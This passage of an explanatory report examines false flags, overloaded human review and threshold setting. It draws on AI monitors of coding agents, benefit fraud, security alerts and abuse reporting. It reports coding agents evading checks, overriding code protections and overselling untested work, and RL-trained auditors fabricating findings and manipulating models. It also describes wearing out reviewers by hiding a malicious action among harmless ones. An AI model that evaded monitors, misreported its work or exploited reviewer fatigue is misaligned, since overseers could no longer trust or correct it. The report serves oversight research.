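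Long runs seem to be harder to judge. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on transcripts in which an agent used tools over many steps than on the other material, and they caught a much smaller share of the real cases of misconduct. Quan and colleagues caution that these transcripts differed in other ways, including the tasks and the kinds of misconduct, so length and tool use may not explain the whole gap.

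An auditor can also err by siding with the agent it is reviewing. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's Hugging Face team warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A reviewer who accepts the suspect's account will miss real cases, while deferring to the flag leads to confirming too many.

### How often coding agents misbehave

Test data usually contain far more misconduct than ordinary use does. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) looked for misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce's own staff.

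An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, looked for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check or review without the user's permission, and overselling, in which it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The judge marked a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. While developing the method, the researchers had a second model argue in each severe case that the agent was innocent and then decide whether the original verdict should stand.

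| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

An operator that flagged every case of overselling would flag about a third of the public sessions. Many of those cases would be trivial. In one, the agent correctly fixed a missing menu link but listed it as "verified" even though it could not see the page. Whether such a flag is false depends on what the operator suspects, as with claimants' honest mistakes.

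One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the public sessions, possibly because that user had given the agent detailed rules about code review. An agent can evade only checks that exist, so a careful user who sets more of them may receive more flags than a careless one. Some users may also have been happy for the agent to skip a step. In one case, an agent repeatedly overrode the protections on shared code, and the user simply asked it for more changes.

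These rates make it possible to estimate how METR's best monitor for reward hacking would perform outside a test. In the table, the monitor is assumed to catch 87% of severe misconduct and flag 5% of innocent sessions. Both percentages could be quite different for the behaviours Transluce studied.

| Share of runs with misconduct | Real cases flagged per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Precision |
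|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, about the mix in METR's test | 783 | 455 | 63% |
| 1.9%, as in the public sessions | 165 | 491 | 25% |
| 0.1%, as in Transluce's own sessions | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Most of the same monitor's flags would be correct in the test, but nearly all would be false at Transluce. The shares for real sessions are only an AI judge's verdicts. If that judge wrongly marked even 1% of innocent sessions as severe, more than half of the 1.9% would be false positives, and precision in the public sessions would be even lower.

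A company can raise far fewer flags than this. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that OpenAI's internal monitor checked tens of millions of coding runs in five months and sent people about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. That is at most 100 per million runs, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. None reached the highest severity level. But IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in ordinary use. The low count could therefore mean that serious misconduct is rare or that the monitor misses much of it.

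### Auditors that learned to find too much

Developers also use AI auditors to look for problems in a model before they release it. The auditor talks to the model in many different scenarios and reports anything worrying. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published by Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to make a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a better auditor. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. For much of the training, they gave the models under investigation hidden instructions to behave badly in some way.

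The researchers first tried two simple rewards for training the auditors. One was based on how concerning the auditor's findings looked, and the other was a yes-or-no reward for investigating models with a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to present conclusions they had not established. The auditor rewarded for concerning findings began pressing models to confess, and the one with the yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative.

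Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. To keep false positives low, they also had to include models with nothing planted. Without these models, an auditor loses nothing by always reporting a problem. If half of the models have nothing planted, such an auditor will be wrong half the time.

The best version of the auditor spent half of its training learning to recognise models without problems. It scored 99.6% for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, where the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. A developer would still need to test such an auditor where problems are rare. If the score means that it wrongly flags 0.4% of models without problems, and only one model in 1,000 has a problem, it would raise about four false alarms for every real one.

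Human investigators can face the same incentive. The Commerce Department's security unit apparently investigated prominent employees to show that it could find threats. An agency that judges investigators by how many cases they confirm gives them little reason to clear anyone. If the agency already tests them with planted cases known to be innocent, it could also give them credit for clearing those cases, much as Rosu and Wang did with their auditors.

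### Which costs carry over from human cases

When misconduct is rare, most flags are false, whether the monitor watches employees or AI agents. Delays and reviewers' time also count the same in both cases, because people bear them either way.

Most of the personal costs of being flagged do not apply to an AI agent. It does not search for bank statements, miss a rent payment or spend seven weeks worrying about the result. A blocked command also does not usually affect the agent's next task, while a suspicion on an employee's file can affect a promotion years later.

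Clearing an agent can also be easier than clearing an employee, whose past work can't be rerun. If a developer has kept the files and instructions, it can run the same task again and see whether the agent repeats the suspicious action. One clean repeat proves little, because an agent may act differently each time, but 100 repeats could show whether the first result was a rare accident or something the agent does often.

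On the other hand, copies of the same monitor tend to make the same mistakes. A benefits officer who misreads a rule affects the claimants in their queue, but a classifier that misreads a common command could block it for every user who needs it, and retrying may not help. If 50,000 people each lose five minutes to the same error, together they lose about 4,200 hours. The developer can correct the error for everyone at once, so how much people lose depends heavily on how quickly someone reports it.

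Flagging an AI agent can harm a person if suspicion passes to the agent's user. An agent's attempt to copy a customer database might be its own mistake, an attacker's trick or the user's instruction. If the operator suspends the user's account while it investigates, an innocent user may lose access to their work and have to explain themselves to an employer. The operator should then count the case as a flag on a person and weigh the harm accordingly.

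## Measuring what flag volume does to human review

The earlier estimates of wrong decisions treated reviewers' error rate and their deference to the flag as fixed. Both may change with the number of flags reviewers receive, so an extra false flag can also delay or worsen the review of other people's cases.

Human review of flags can get worse in three ways. Flags may arrive almost as fast as reviewers can clear them, which creates a queue. Reviewers may get tired or start giving the same answer out of habit. And if few of the flags are justified, reviewers may overlook the real cases even when they are rested and have plenty of time. An operator needs to know which is happening because the remedies differ. For example, hiring a second reviewer shortens a queue, but both reviewers will still see mostly false flags.

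### How queues build up

Suppose a reviewer can clear 100 flags a day on average and only 80 arrive. A few flags will usually be waiting anyway, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average backlog, including the flag under review, is *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the load, or arrivals divided by capacity.

| Flags arriving per day | Average backlog | Average time from arrival to decision (eight-hour day) |
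|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 81 | 4.3 | 25 minutes |
| 95 | 19 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 96 | 24 | 2 hours |

One more flag a day adds about a quarter of a flag to the average backlog when 80 flags arrive a day, but five flags when 95 arrive. Each flag in the backlog adds one day to claimants' total waiting time every working day. If a day's wait costs a claimant £5, the extra flag costs about £1.30 in delay at 80 arrivals and £25 at 95. An agency whose reviewers are already busy will underestimate the cost of more flags if it uses last year's average delay.

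If 105 flags arrive each day, the backlog grows by five a day and passes 100 after about a month of workdays, unless reviewers start to rush.

The backlog also depends on how much review times vary. If every review took the same time, the average backlog at 95 flags a day would be about 10 instead of 19. If a few very long cases tripled the variance that the standard model assumes, the average would be about 37.

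In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use this property to show how an AI assistant can speed up the average task and still lengthen the queue. The assistant drafts an answer, a person checks it, and any error the person misses comes back later as extra work. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand and 51 minutes with AI, but the AI-assisted times vary much more because a few tasks need long corrections. If one task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive more often than about three every four hours. An agency that uses AI to summarise its flags could therefore report quicker reviews while claimants wait longer.

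### How congestion affects the care reviewers take

When the queue is long, time spent on one case delays every case behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a reviewer weighs this delay against the harm an undetected error would do. In their model, the reviewer skips any draft whose chance of containing an error is below *θ* / (*κK*). Here *θ* is the value of the reviewer's time, which rises with congestion, *K* is the loss from an undetected error, and *κ* measures how quickly checking finds errors.

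The paper compares two workloads that differ only in how often risky drafts turn up. Risky drafts need more checking and create more corrections, so the second workload, which has more of them, has a longer queue and makes the reviewer's time about three times as valuable. The cut-off for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so a draft with a 20% chance of error is checked only under the first workload. For a draft with a 50% chance of error, the paper's formula cuts the checking time from about 46 minutes to 13. Reviewers therefore check each draft less carefully when errors are more common.

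The reviewers in this model skip flags because they are rationing their time sensibly, not because they are tired or biased, so telling them to concentrate harder would not help. This result is mathematical, though, and needs testing on people who review flags. The harm from a skipped flag also depends on whether the reviewer closes it, which may miss a real wrong, or confirms it, which harms someone who may be innocent.

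### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest recent experiment on tiredness and habit comes from Anthropic, which tested how well people review the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They approved or rejected the agent's commands as it asked for permission in a special test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

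In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with its automated classifier's verdicts on the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
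| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Blocking every command that either of them rejected would have caught 89.6%. The classifier also blocks some harmless actions, but Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless ones.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's detection rate did not change with session length. Tiredness may explain the testers' decline but not most of their misses, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The experiment also doesn't separate tiredness from expectation. A tester who reached the fiftieth prompt had seen only routine commands and may have stopped looking for anything else.

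Anthropic was studying its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also does not say that it assigned session lengths at random. If careless testers clicked through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts, and detection would seem to fall even if no tester became less attentive.

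Figures from ordinary use also suggest that people approve commands out of habit. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not necessarily a problem, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people are willing to disagree with the agent when they are asked to make one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones.

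Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. The approval rate leaves out these unreviewed actions, so it understates how much reviewing people have given up.

### A simulation in which more review is less safe

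If people review less carefully as the number of cases grows, sending them every case could be worse than sending only some. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* by simulating the review of 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A model scores each action and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The rest run without review.

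The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity. Each further review lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews would have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action after 45 reviews and a 20% chance after 65.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
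|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity in the table, sending everything to the reviewer let more danger through, because the extra reviews used up attention needed for later actions.

This result depends on the assumed tiredness curve, which Turan did not fit to data from real people. A reviewer who tired much more slowly could do best by seeing every action. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never takes a break. Two-thirds of the simulated actions are dangerous, far more than in ordinary use.

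Anthropic's figures allow a rough check against real people. Suppose reviewers catch 5% of dangerous actions when they see every action, and 17% of the dangerous actions they are shown when they see only half. Showing them half would be safer as long as that half contained at least 29% of the dangerous actions, which even a weak scoring model should manage. But this comparison assumes that the number of prompts caused the drop in the catch rate, and reviewers would still miss at least 83% of the dangerous actions under either policy.

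Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. If the system sends 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to miss anything. Flagging harmless actions can therefore help an attacker even if no innocent person suffers from it.

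### Why people miss what they rarely see

Reviewers can make more errors when what they are looking for is rare, even if they are rested and have no queue. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

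A similar pattern appeared in a game that imitates airport baggage screening. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

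Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. They found that people wanted stronger evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more targets but usually raised fewer false alarms. They found no consistent change in how well people could tell targets from other objects.

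When justified flags are rare, reviewers who expect most flags to be false will probably clear innocent people more readily but also dismiss more real cases. In the worked example, only 8.3% of flags were justified. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 20% of justified flags at that level, they would miss 180 of the 900 real cases that the software flagged, more than the 100 it failed to flag. An operator who looked only at the software's detection rate would overlook 180 of the 280 missed cases.

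The precision of the flags matters here, not the base rate. Fraud can be very rare in the population and still be common in the reviewers' queue if the flags are precise. Adding many false flags makes real cases rarer in the queue, even if the system catches just as many of them.

The laboratory results may overstate the effect on reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work. Smaller studies also tended to report more extreme results, which may mean some weaker findings were never published. Searching an image also differs from reading a file, where a reviewer can ask questions and look for more evidence. But professional radiologists and baggage screeners showed no reliable difference from novices, so experience alone may not protect a reviewer from the effect.

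### What security analysts report

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks, face these problems. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

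The title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". That was one person's impression, and the interviews showed that many of these alarms, which analysts call benign triggers, had correctly detected what they were designed to detect. One customer sold drop tables, a type of folding table, and every sale set off an alarm because the words "drop table" also appear in attacks on databases. The alarm was useless to the analyst, but switching it off could have hidden a real attack.

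Some analysts also feared reporting too little. Centres that monitor other companies' systems may pass on every doubtful alarm to avoid looking incompetent or being fined. This protects the analyst but moves the work to the customer. Some centres also judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissal.

Missing a real alarm can do serious harm. In 2013, attackers stole card data from Target, a large US retailer. Its new security software had detected the malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which ignored it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical about the alarm. This is plausible, but one breach cannot show that earlier false alarms caused the mistake.

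The interviews recorded analysts' opinions and did not measure how many attacks they missed. The researchers also recruited participants through their own contacts. An earlier interview study by other researchers found that analysts did not consider false alarms a major problem. The two findings may be compatible if analysts accept benign triggers as a normal part of the job.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 115 million alerts from a centre at an American supercomputing facility over the four years to 2022, or about 79,000 a day. The centre had 227 reports of true attacks in the 20 years to 2022, or about 11 a year (Yang, 2024). One attack can set off many alerts, so these figures do not give the precision of the alerts, but they do show that no team could read every alert with care.

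### Reports that banks and platforms send to the authorities

Companies also send reports to public authorities, which then have to deal with the volume. Banks must report transactions they suspect involve money laundering. They risk heavy fines for failing to report but usually lose little by filing an unnecessary report, so they have good reason to file when unsure. American financial institutions file millions of these reports a year.

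Little public evidence exists on how this volume affects the people who use the reports, partly because the reports are confidential. Investigators often search them in a database instead of reading each one as it arrives. An unnecessary report may therefore do less damage than it would if investigators had to read every one, though it still leaves an innocent customer's details on file.

More is known about reports of child sexual abuse online. US platforms must report abuse images they find to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs it and passes the reports to police in the US and abroad. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* gives a total of 21.3 million reports for 2025.

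*How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (Stanford Internet Observatory, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people from technology companies, police forces and civil society. Many of them considered the reporting system enormously valuable, and it has led to the rescue of children. But police were overwhelmed and often could not tell which reports to investigate first. If two reports each described a person who uploaded one image, police might have no way to tell from the reports which would lead nowhere and which would uncover continuing abuse.

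Missing details made this worse, because platforms often did not indicate that an image was a widely shared meme, or whether an employee had looked at it. If nobody at the platform had, police might need a warrant to open the file. Evidence could also be lost during delays, because platforms had to keep the material for only 90 days at the time, a period Congress has since lengthened.

Automated reporting can produce large numbers of flags with almost no value. In 2025, Amazon sent about 1.1 million reports after scanning data for training AI models. It later reviewed them, withdrew 1,093,671 (99.6%) as false positives, and confirmed 4,376. NCMEC noted that the reports held no usable information about an offender or victim, so they probably put few innocent people under investigation. It is unclear how much police time they took, since a report with no leads may never have reached an investigator.

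Reports of AI-related abuse material misled the public for months about how much of it AI was producing. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society blames an ambiguous checkbox on the reporting form, which could make old images in training data, newly generated images and text requests for such images all look the same.

Police have also had trouble with reports about individual users. According to The Washington Times (2026), investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports lacked the information needed to open an investigation. Closing a report for this reason does not clear the person it names, so an account of costs should list the report as unresolved.

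### Whether sorting and grouping help

Grouping similar flags reduces the number of separate decisions reviewers have to make. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with NCMEC to combine reports of the same viral image into one. In a letter to a US senator, Meta (2026) credits this with much of the 2024 fall in reports. The company also found that a coding error at NCMEC was sending low-priority reports straight to police task forces. Meta says the fix cut the number of reports not involving abuse images that reached the task forces by about 45%.

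Meta wrote the letter to answer criticism from NCMEC, and its figures show that volume fell, but not that investigations improved. The queue model suggests that lower volume alone could shrink the backlog. If a reviewer who can clear 100 flags a day received about 52 instead of 95, a 45% drop, the average backlog would fall from 19 to about one.

Reviewing urgent flags first shortens their wait but doesn't reduce the total work. Suppose 20 of the 95 daily flags are urgent and the reviewer always takes them next. By the standard queue formula, the average wait before an urgent review starts falls from 91 minutes to about 6, while the average for the others rises to 114. This is a good exchange if the urgent label is reliable. If it isn't, some real cases will wait longer than before. Innocent people with low-priority flags will wait longer either way.

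Sorting can also counter the effects of rarity if it removes mostly false flags, because real cases then make up a larger share of what the reviewer sees. An operator should check a random sample of the removed flags, as it would sample unflagged cases.

Planting known cases among real ones is another way to restore attention. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in only 10% of the images. The researchers added 50 images and told students after each answer whether a T had been there. For some students, all the added images contained a T; for the others, half did. With these additions, students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed very low.

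This worked mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting obvious benefit fraud might do little to help reviewers notice subtler fraud. Becker and colleagues also list several remedies that had failed in earlier studies, including filming people while they searched and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Making people wait before they answered did not remove the effect either, so a compulsory pause on each flag may slow reviewers down without solving the problem.

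### Measures that reveal overload

Average completion time is a poor measure of overload because it covers only closed cases. A team that closes the easy ones first will look fast while the hard ones wait for months. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend recording the total human time each case takes, including later corrections, as well as how much that time varies and how heavily loaded the team is.

| What to record | Sign of trouble | Likely cause |
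|---|---|---|
| Flags arriving as a share of what reviewers can clear | Close to 100% | Queue |
| Age of open flags | The oldest cases get older every week | Queue |
| Time spent on each review | Reviews get shorter as the backlog grows | Rationing of attention |
| Detection of planted cases during a shift | Falls late in the shift and recovers after a break | Tiredness |
| Detection of planted cases at the start of a shift | Lower on work where fewer flags are justified | Rarity |
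| Rules and settings that skip review | More people use them | Too many requests for approval |

A high approval rate isn't enough to show that reviewers are overloaded, because most cases may be harmless. Correct verdicts can be misleading too. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that 12 security staff judged real alarms correctly 83% of the time but could hardly ever justify their verdicts correctly. An operator should therefore also ask reviewers to explain a sample of their decisions.

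If reviewers caught 17% of planted cases early in a shift and 5% late in it, 100 planted cases at each time would usually be enough to show that the difference was not due to chance. The results may slightly overstate how well reviewers normally perform, since planted cases can make them more alert.

The test also adds to the queue. For a reviewer who already receives 80 flags a day, planting 200 cases over 20 working days would add ten a day and raise the average backlog from 4 to 9. Spreading them over 100 days would raise the backlog only to about 4.6.

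## Setting the threshold for a flag

To choose a threshold, an agency can compare the benefit it expects from a flag with the harm it expects the flag to cause everyone affected, including people whose own cases wait longer or get less care because reviewers are busy.

### The rule

The calculation needs five quantities:

- *r* is the chance that the case is real, so that a flag would be justified.
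- *B* is the average gain from flagging a real case.
- *C* is the average cost to a person flagged without cause: the scrutiny itself, plus the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the resulting loss.
- *c* is the cost of one review.
- *k* is the damage that one more flag does to the review of other cases.

A flag gains *rB* on average. It costs innocent people (1 − *r*)*C* on average, and the agency pays *c* and causes *k* whether or not the case is real. The flag is therefore worthwhile if *rB* > (1 − *r*)*C* + *c* + *k*. Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives the rule:

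*r* > (*C* + *c* + *k*) / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that stopping a typical fraud saves £5,000 and reviewers recognise 80% of the real cases they see, so *B* is £4,000. Scrutiny costs an innocent person £120 and carries a 2% chance of a wrong decision that costs them a further £5,000, so *C* is £120 + £100 = £220. A review costs £60.

| Costs included | Calculation | Flag if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
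| Reviewers' time only | 60 / 4,000 | 1.5% |
| Plus harm to innocent people | 280 / 4,220 | 6.6% |
| Plus damage to other reviews, with *k* at £150 | 430 / 4,220 | 10.2% |

An agency that counts only its reviewers' time would accept about 66 false flags to catch one more real case, but about nine if it counted every cost.

The rule requires a probability of fraud, but a score of 10 out of 100 may not mean a 10% chance. The agency can check by grouping past cases by score and calculating the share of each group that turned out to be fraud.

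### Why the average can mislead

An agency can have good precision overall and still be flagging too many people. Suppose it raises 1,000 flags, and *k* stays at £150.

| Group | Flags | Justified | Precision | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100 | 60 | 60% | £210,200 |
| Middle scores | 300 | 75 | 25% | £187,500 |
| Lowest flagged scores | 600 | 30 | 5% | −£131,400 |
| All flags | 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% | £266,300 |

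The overall precision of 16.5% is well above 10.2%, but dropping the 600 flags in the lowest group would raise the net gain to £397,700, even though the agency would miss 30 more real cases. The agency should therefore measure precision among cases just above the threshold.

The same mistake is possible in the other direction. In the earlier worked example, only 8.3% of flags were justified, which is below 10.2%. That alone doesn't justify switching the system off, because its highest-scoring flags may be far more precise than the rest.

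### Finding the threshold by repetition

The damage from one more flag depends on how busy reviewers already are, as the queue example showed. The agency needs *k* to set the threshold, but *k* depends on the number of flags, which the threshold determines. The agency can try a threshold, estimate *k* at the resulting volume and apply the rule again. The table assumes a team that can clear 120 flags a day.

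| Threshold tried | Flags per day | *k* at that volume | Threshold from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 105 | £600 | 20.9% |
| 20.9% | 65 | £45 | 7.7% |
| 14% | 80 | £84 | 8.6% |
| 10.2% | 90 | £150 | 10.2% |

At a threshold of 6.6%, the team is so busy that the rule gives a much higher threshold. At 20.9%, reviewers have plenty of spare time, and the rule gives a lower one. If the agency always switched straight to the threshold the rule gave, it could swing between too many flags and too few. It should move only part of the way each time, until the threshold it tries matches the one the rule gives.

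There is only one such point as long as a higher threshold means fewer flags and fewer flags mean a lower *k*. The point moves when, for example, reviewers go on holiday or claims rise sharply, so the agency needs to repeat the calculation.

### Uncertain inputs

Each row of this table changes one input from the example and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
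| *B* is £2,000 | 19.4% |
| *B* is £8,000 | 5.2% |
| Chance of a wrong decision is 10.9%, not 2% | 18.8% |
| A wrong decision costs £26,000 | 18.3% |
| Scrutiny costs £240 | 12.7% |
| A review costs £120 | 11.6% |
| *k* is £50 | 7.8% |

The 10.9% comes from the earlier example in which reviewers deferred to one false flag in ten, and £26,000 is roughly the Dutch government's flat payment to victims of the childcare benefits scandal. Both figures matter more than a doubling in the price of scrutiny. An agency with little money for research should therefore first find out what it gains from a real case and how often its reviewers are wrong.

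If the agency cannot narrow down an input, it should average the input's possible values and then calculate the threshold, rather than average the thresholds. Suppose *B* is equally likely to be £2,000 or £8,000. The average of the two thresholds is 12.3%, but putting the average gain of £5,000 into the rule gives 8.2%. The correct threshold is 8.2% because the expected gain from a flag changes in direct proportion to *B*, but the threshold does not.

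People may also disagree about what counts as a real case. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three AI models playing different kinds of reviewer labelled the same 125 actions by a coding agent. The "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Staff at a real agency could disagree in the same way about what "suspicious" means, and they would then have to agree on a definition before they could meaningfully estimate *r*.

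### When a missed case could be catastrophic

A very large *B* lowers the threshold towards zero. If catching a real case were worth £10 million and the other inputs stayed the same, the agency should flag any case with more than about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being real. If it were worth £1 billion, the figure would be about 1 in 2.3 million, which in practice could mean flagging almost every case.

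*Oversight Has a Capacity* reaches this result with its own weighting of errors. Turan counted letting through one of the most dangerous actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. By that measure, it is worth stopping any action with more than a 2% chance of being one of them. The software could not separate safe actions from dangerous ones well enough, so the best policy was to send almost everything to a person. That policy assumed a reviewer who never tired, and sending fewer actions was safer with the tiring reviewer described earlier.

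The rule gives the same result if *k* includes the catastrophes that tired reviewers miss. Suppose that every 100,000 extra flags cause reviewers to miss one catastrophe they would otherwise have caught. This adds *B*/100,000 to *k*. When *B* is £1 billion, the addition is £10,000, which raises the threshold from 1 in 2.3 million to about 1 in 96,000. However large *B* becomes, the threshold never falls below 1 in 100,000, because at that probability an extra flag is as likely to make reviewers miss a catastrophe as to help them catch one.

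### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Low thresholds are easiest to defend when a missed case can lead to deaths. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press, 2026, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*). OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided the case did not meet its threshold. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: the attacker's mother and stepbrother, five children and a teacher (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

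Two weeks later, in a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained that human reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning". The flag was justified, and a lower threshold in the software would have made no difference because it had already flagged the account. The important threshold was the second one, which reviewers used to decide whether to tell the police.

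Reviewers may have disagreed about the account. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had looked at the account and some wanted to contact the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations, which OpenAI denies, that the company's global affairs team overruled such recommendations. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general says the company has refused to hand over the conversations, so outsiders can't easily judge how clear the warning was.

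OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can tell the police, as The Next Web (2026) also reported. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April that the company had not referred it. O'Leary also wrote that work on the new criteria began "several months ago", so some of it may have come before the shooting. Looser criteria don't affect old cases unless someone reviews them again.

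The rule shows why the old threshold may have been too high. Suppose an attack would kill eight people, each life is valued at £2 million, and telling the police has a 10% chance of preventing it. *B* is then £1.6 million. Suppose also that a police visit does £2,000 of harm to an innocent user, including distress, and that each report costs £1,000 in police time and damage to other work. OpenAI should then report any user with more than about a 1 in 530 chance of carrying out such an attack. Few people would describe a risk of 1 in 530 as credible and imminent planning. If the police had only a 1% chance of preventing the attack, the threshold would still be only about 1 in 54.

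The shooting alone cannot settle where the threshold should be, since people are discussing this account only because of what its owner did. OpenAI would also need to know how many other users had similar conversations and harmed nobody. If it set the threshold at 1 in 530, then among cases near that threshold it could send the police to hundreds of innocent people for each attacker. Some of them would be teenagers writing fiction or people who had confided in a chatbot during a crisis. It would do further harm if others then stopped confiding in the chatbot.

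The threshold also affects how many reports the police have to read. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US child-abuse clearing house NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. If the company reported possible violence on that scale, the police could easily overlook the few reports that mattered. The law professor Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that AI companies should be open about how they handle such cases instead of sending more reports to the police. Someone would still have to choose a threshold, though openness would help outsiders judge it.

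The banned user still had access to ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the attacker's name. Better detection of returning users might have given reviewers more evidence without lowering the threshold for anyone else.

### Alternatives to moving the threshold

With a higher threshold, a monitor flags fewer innocent people but misses more real cases. Several other changes can reduce one of these harms without increasing the other as much.

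The most useful step is often an easy second check before anyone contacts the person. HMRC could have cleared 5,327 Child Benefit claimants by checking payroll records it already held. For coding agents, Jarmak similarly recommends sending each kind of detection to the simplest mechanism that can check it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes reviewers who can dismiss a flag, give it low priority or send it for closer human review.

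Suppose 10% of 1,000 flags are justified, and a £5 check removes 70% of the false flags but also 5% of the justified ones.

| | No second check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases reviewed | 100 | 95 |
| Innocent people contacted | 900 | 270 |
| Precision | 10% | 26% |
| Net gain | −£8,000 | £238,950 |

The agency could then lower its first threshold. With these figures, the check would be worth running on any case with more than a 3.6% chance of being real, compared with 10.2% for a full review. The agency could catch more fraud and still contact fewer innocent people. The check needs to use different evidence from the original flag, though, because having a second person read the same misleading wage record would remove few mistakes.

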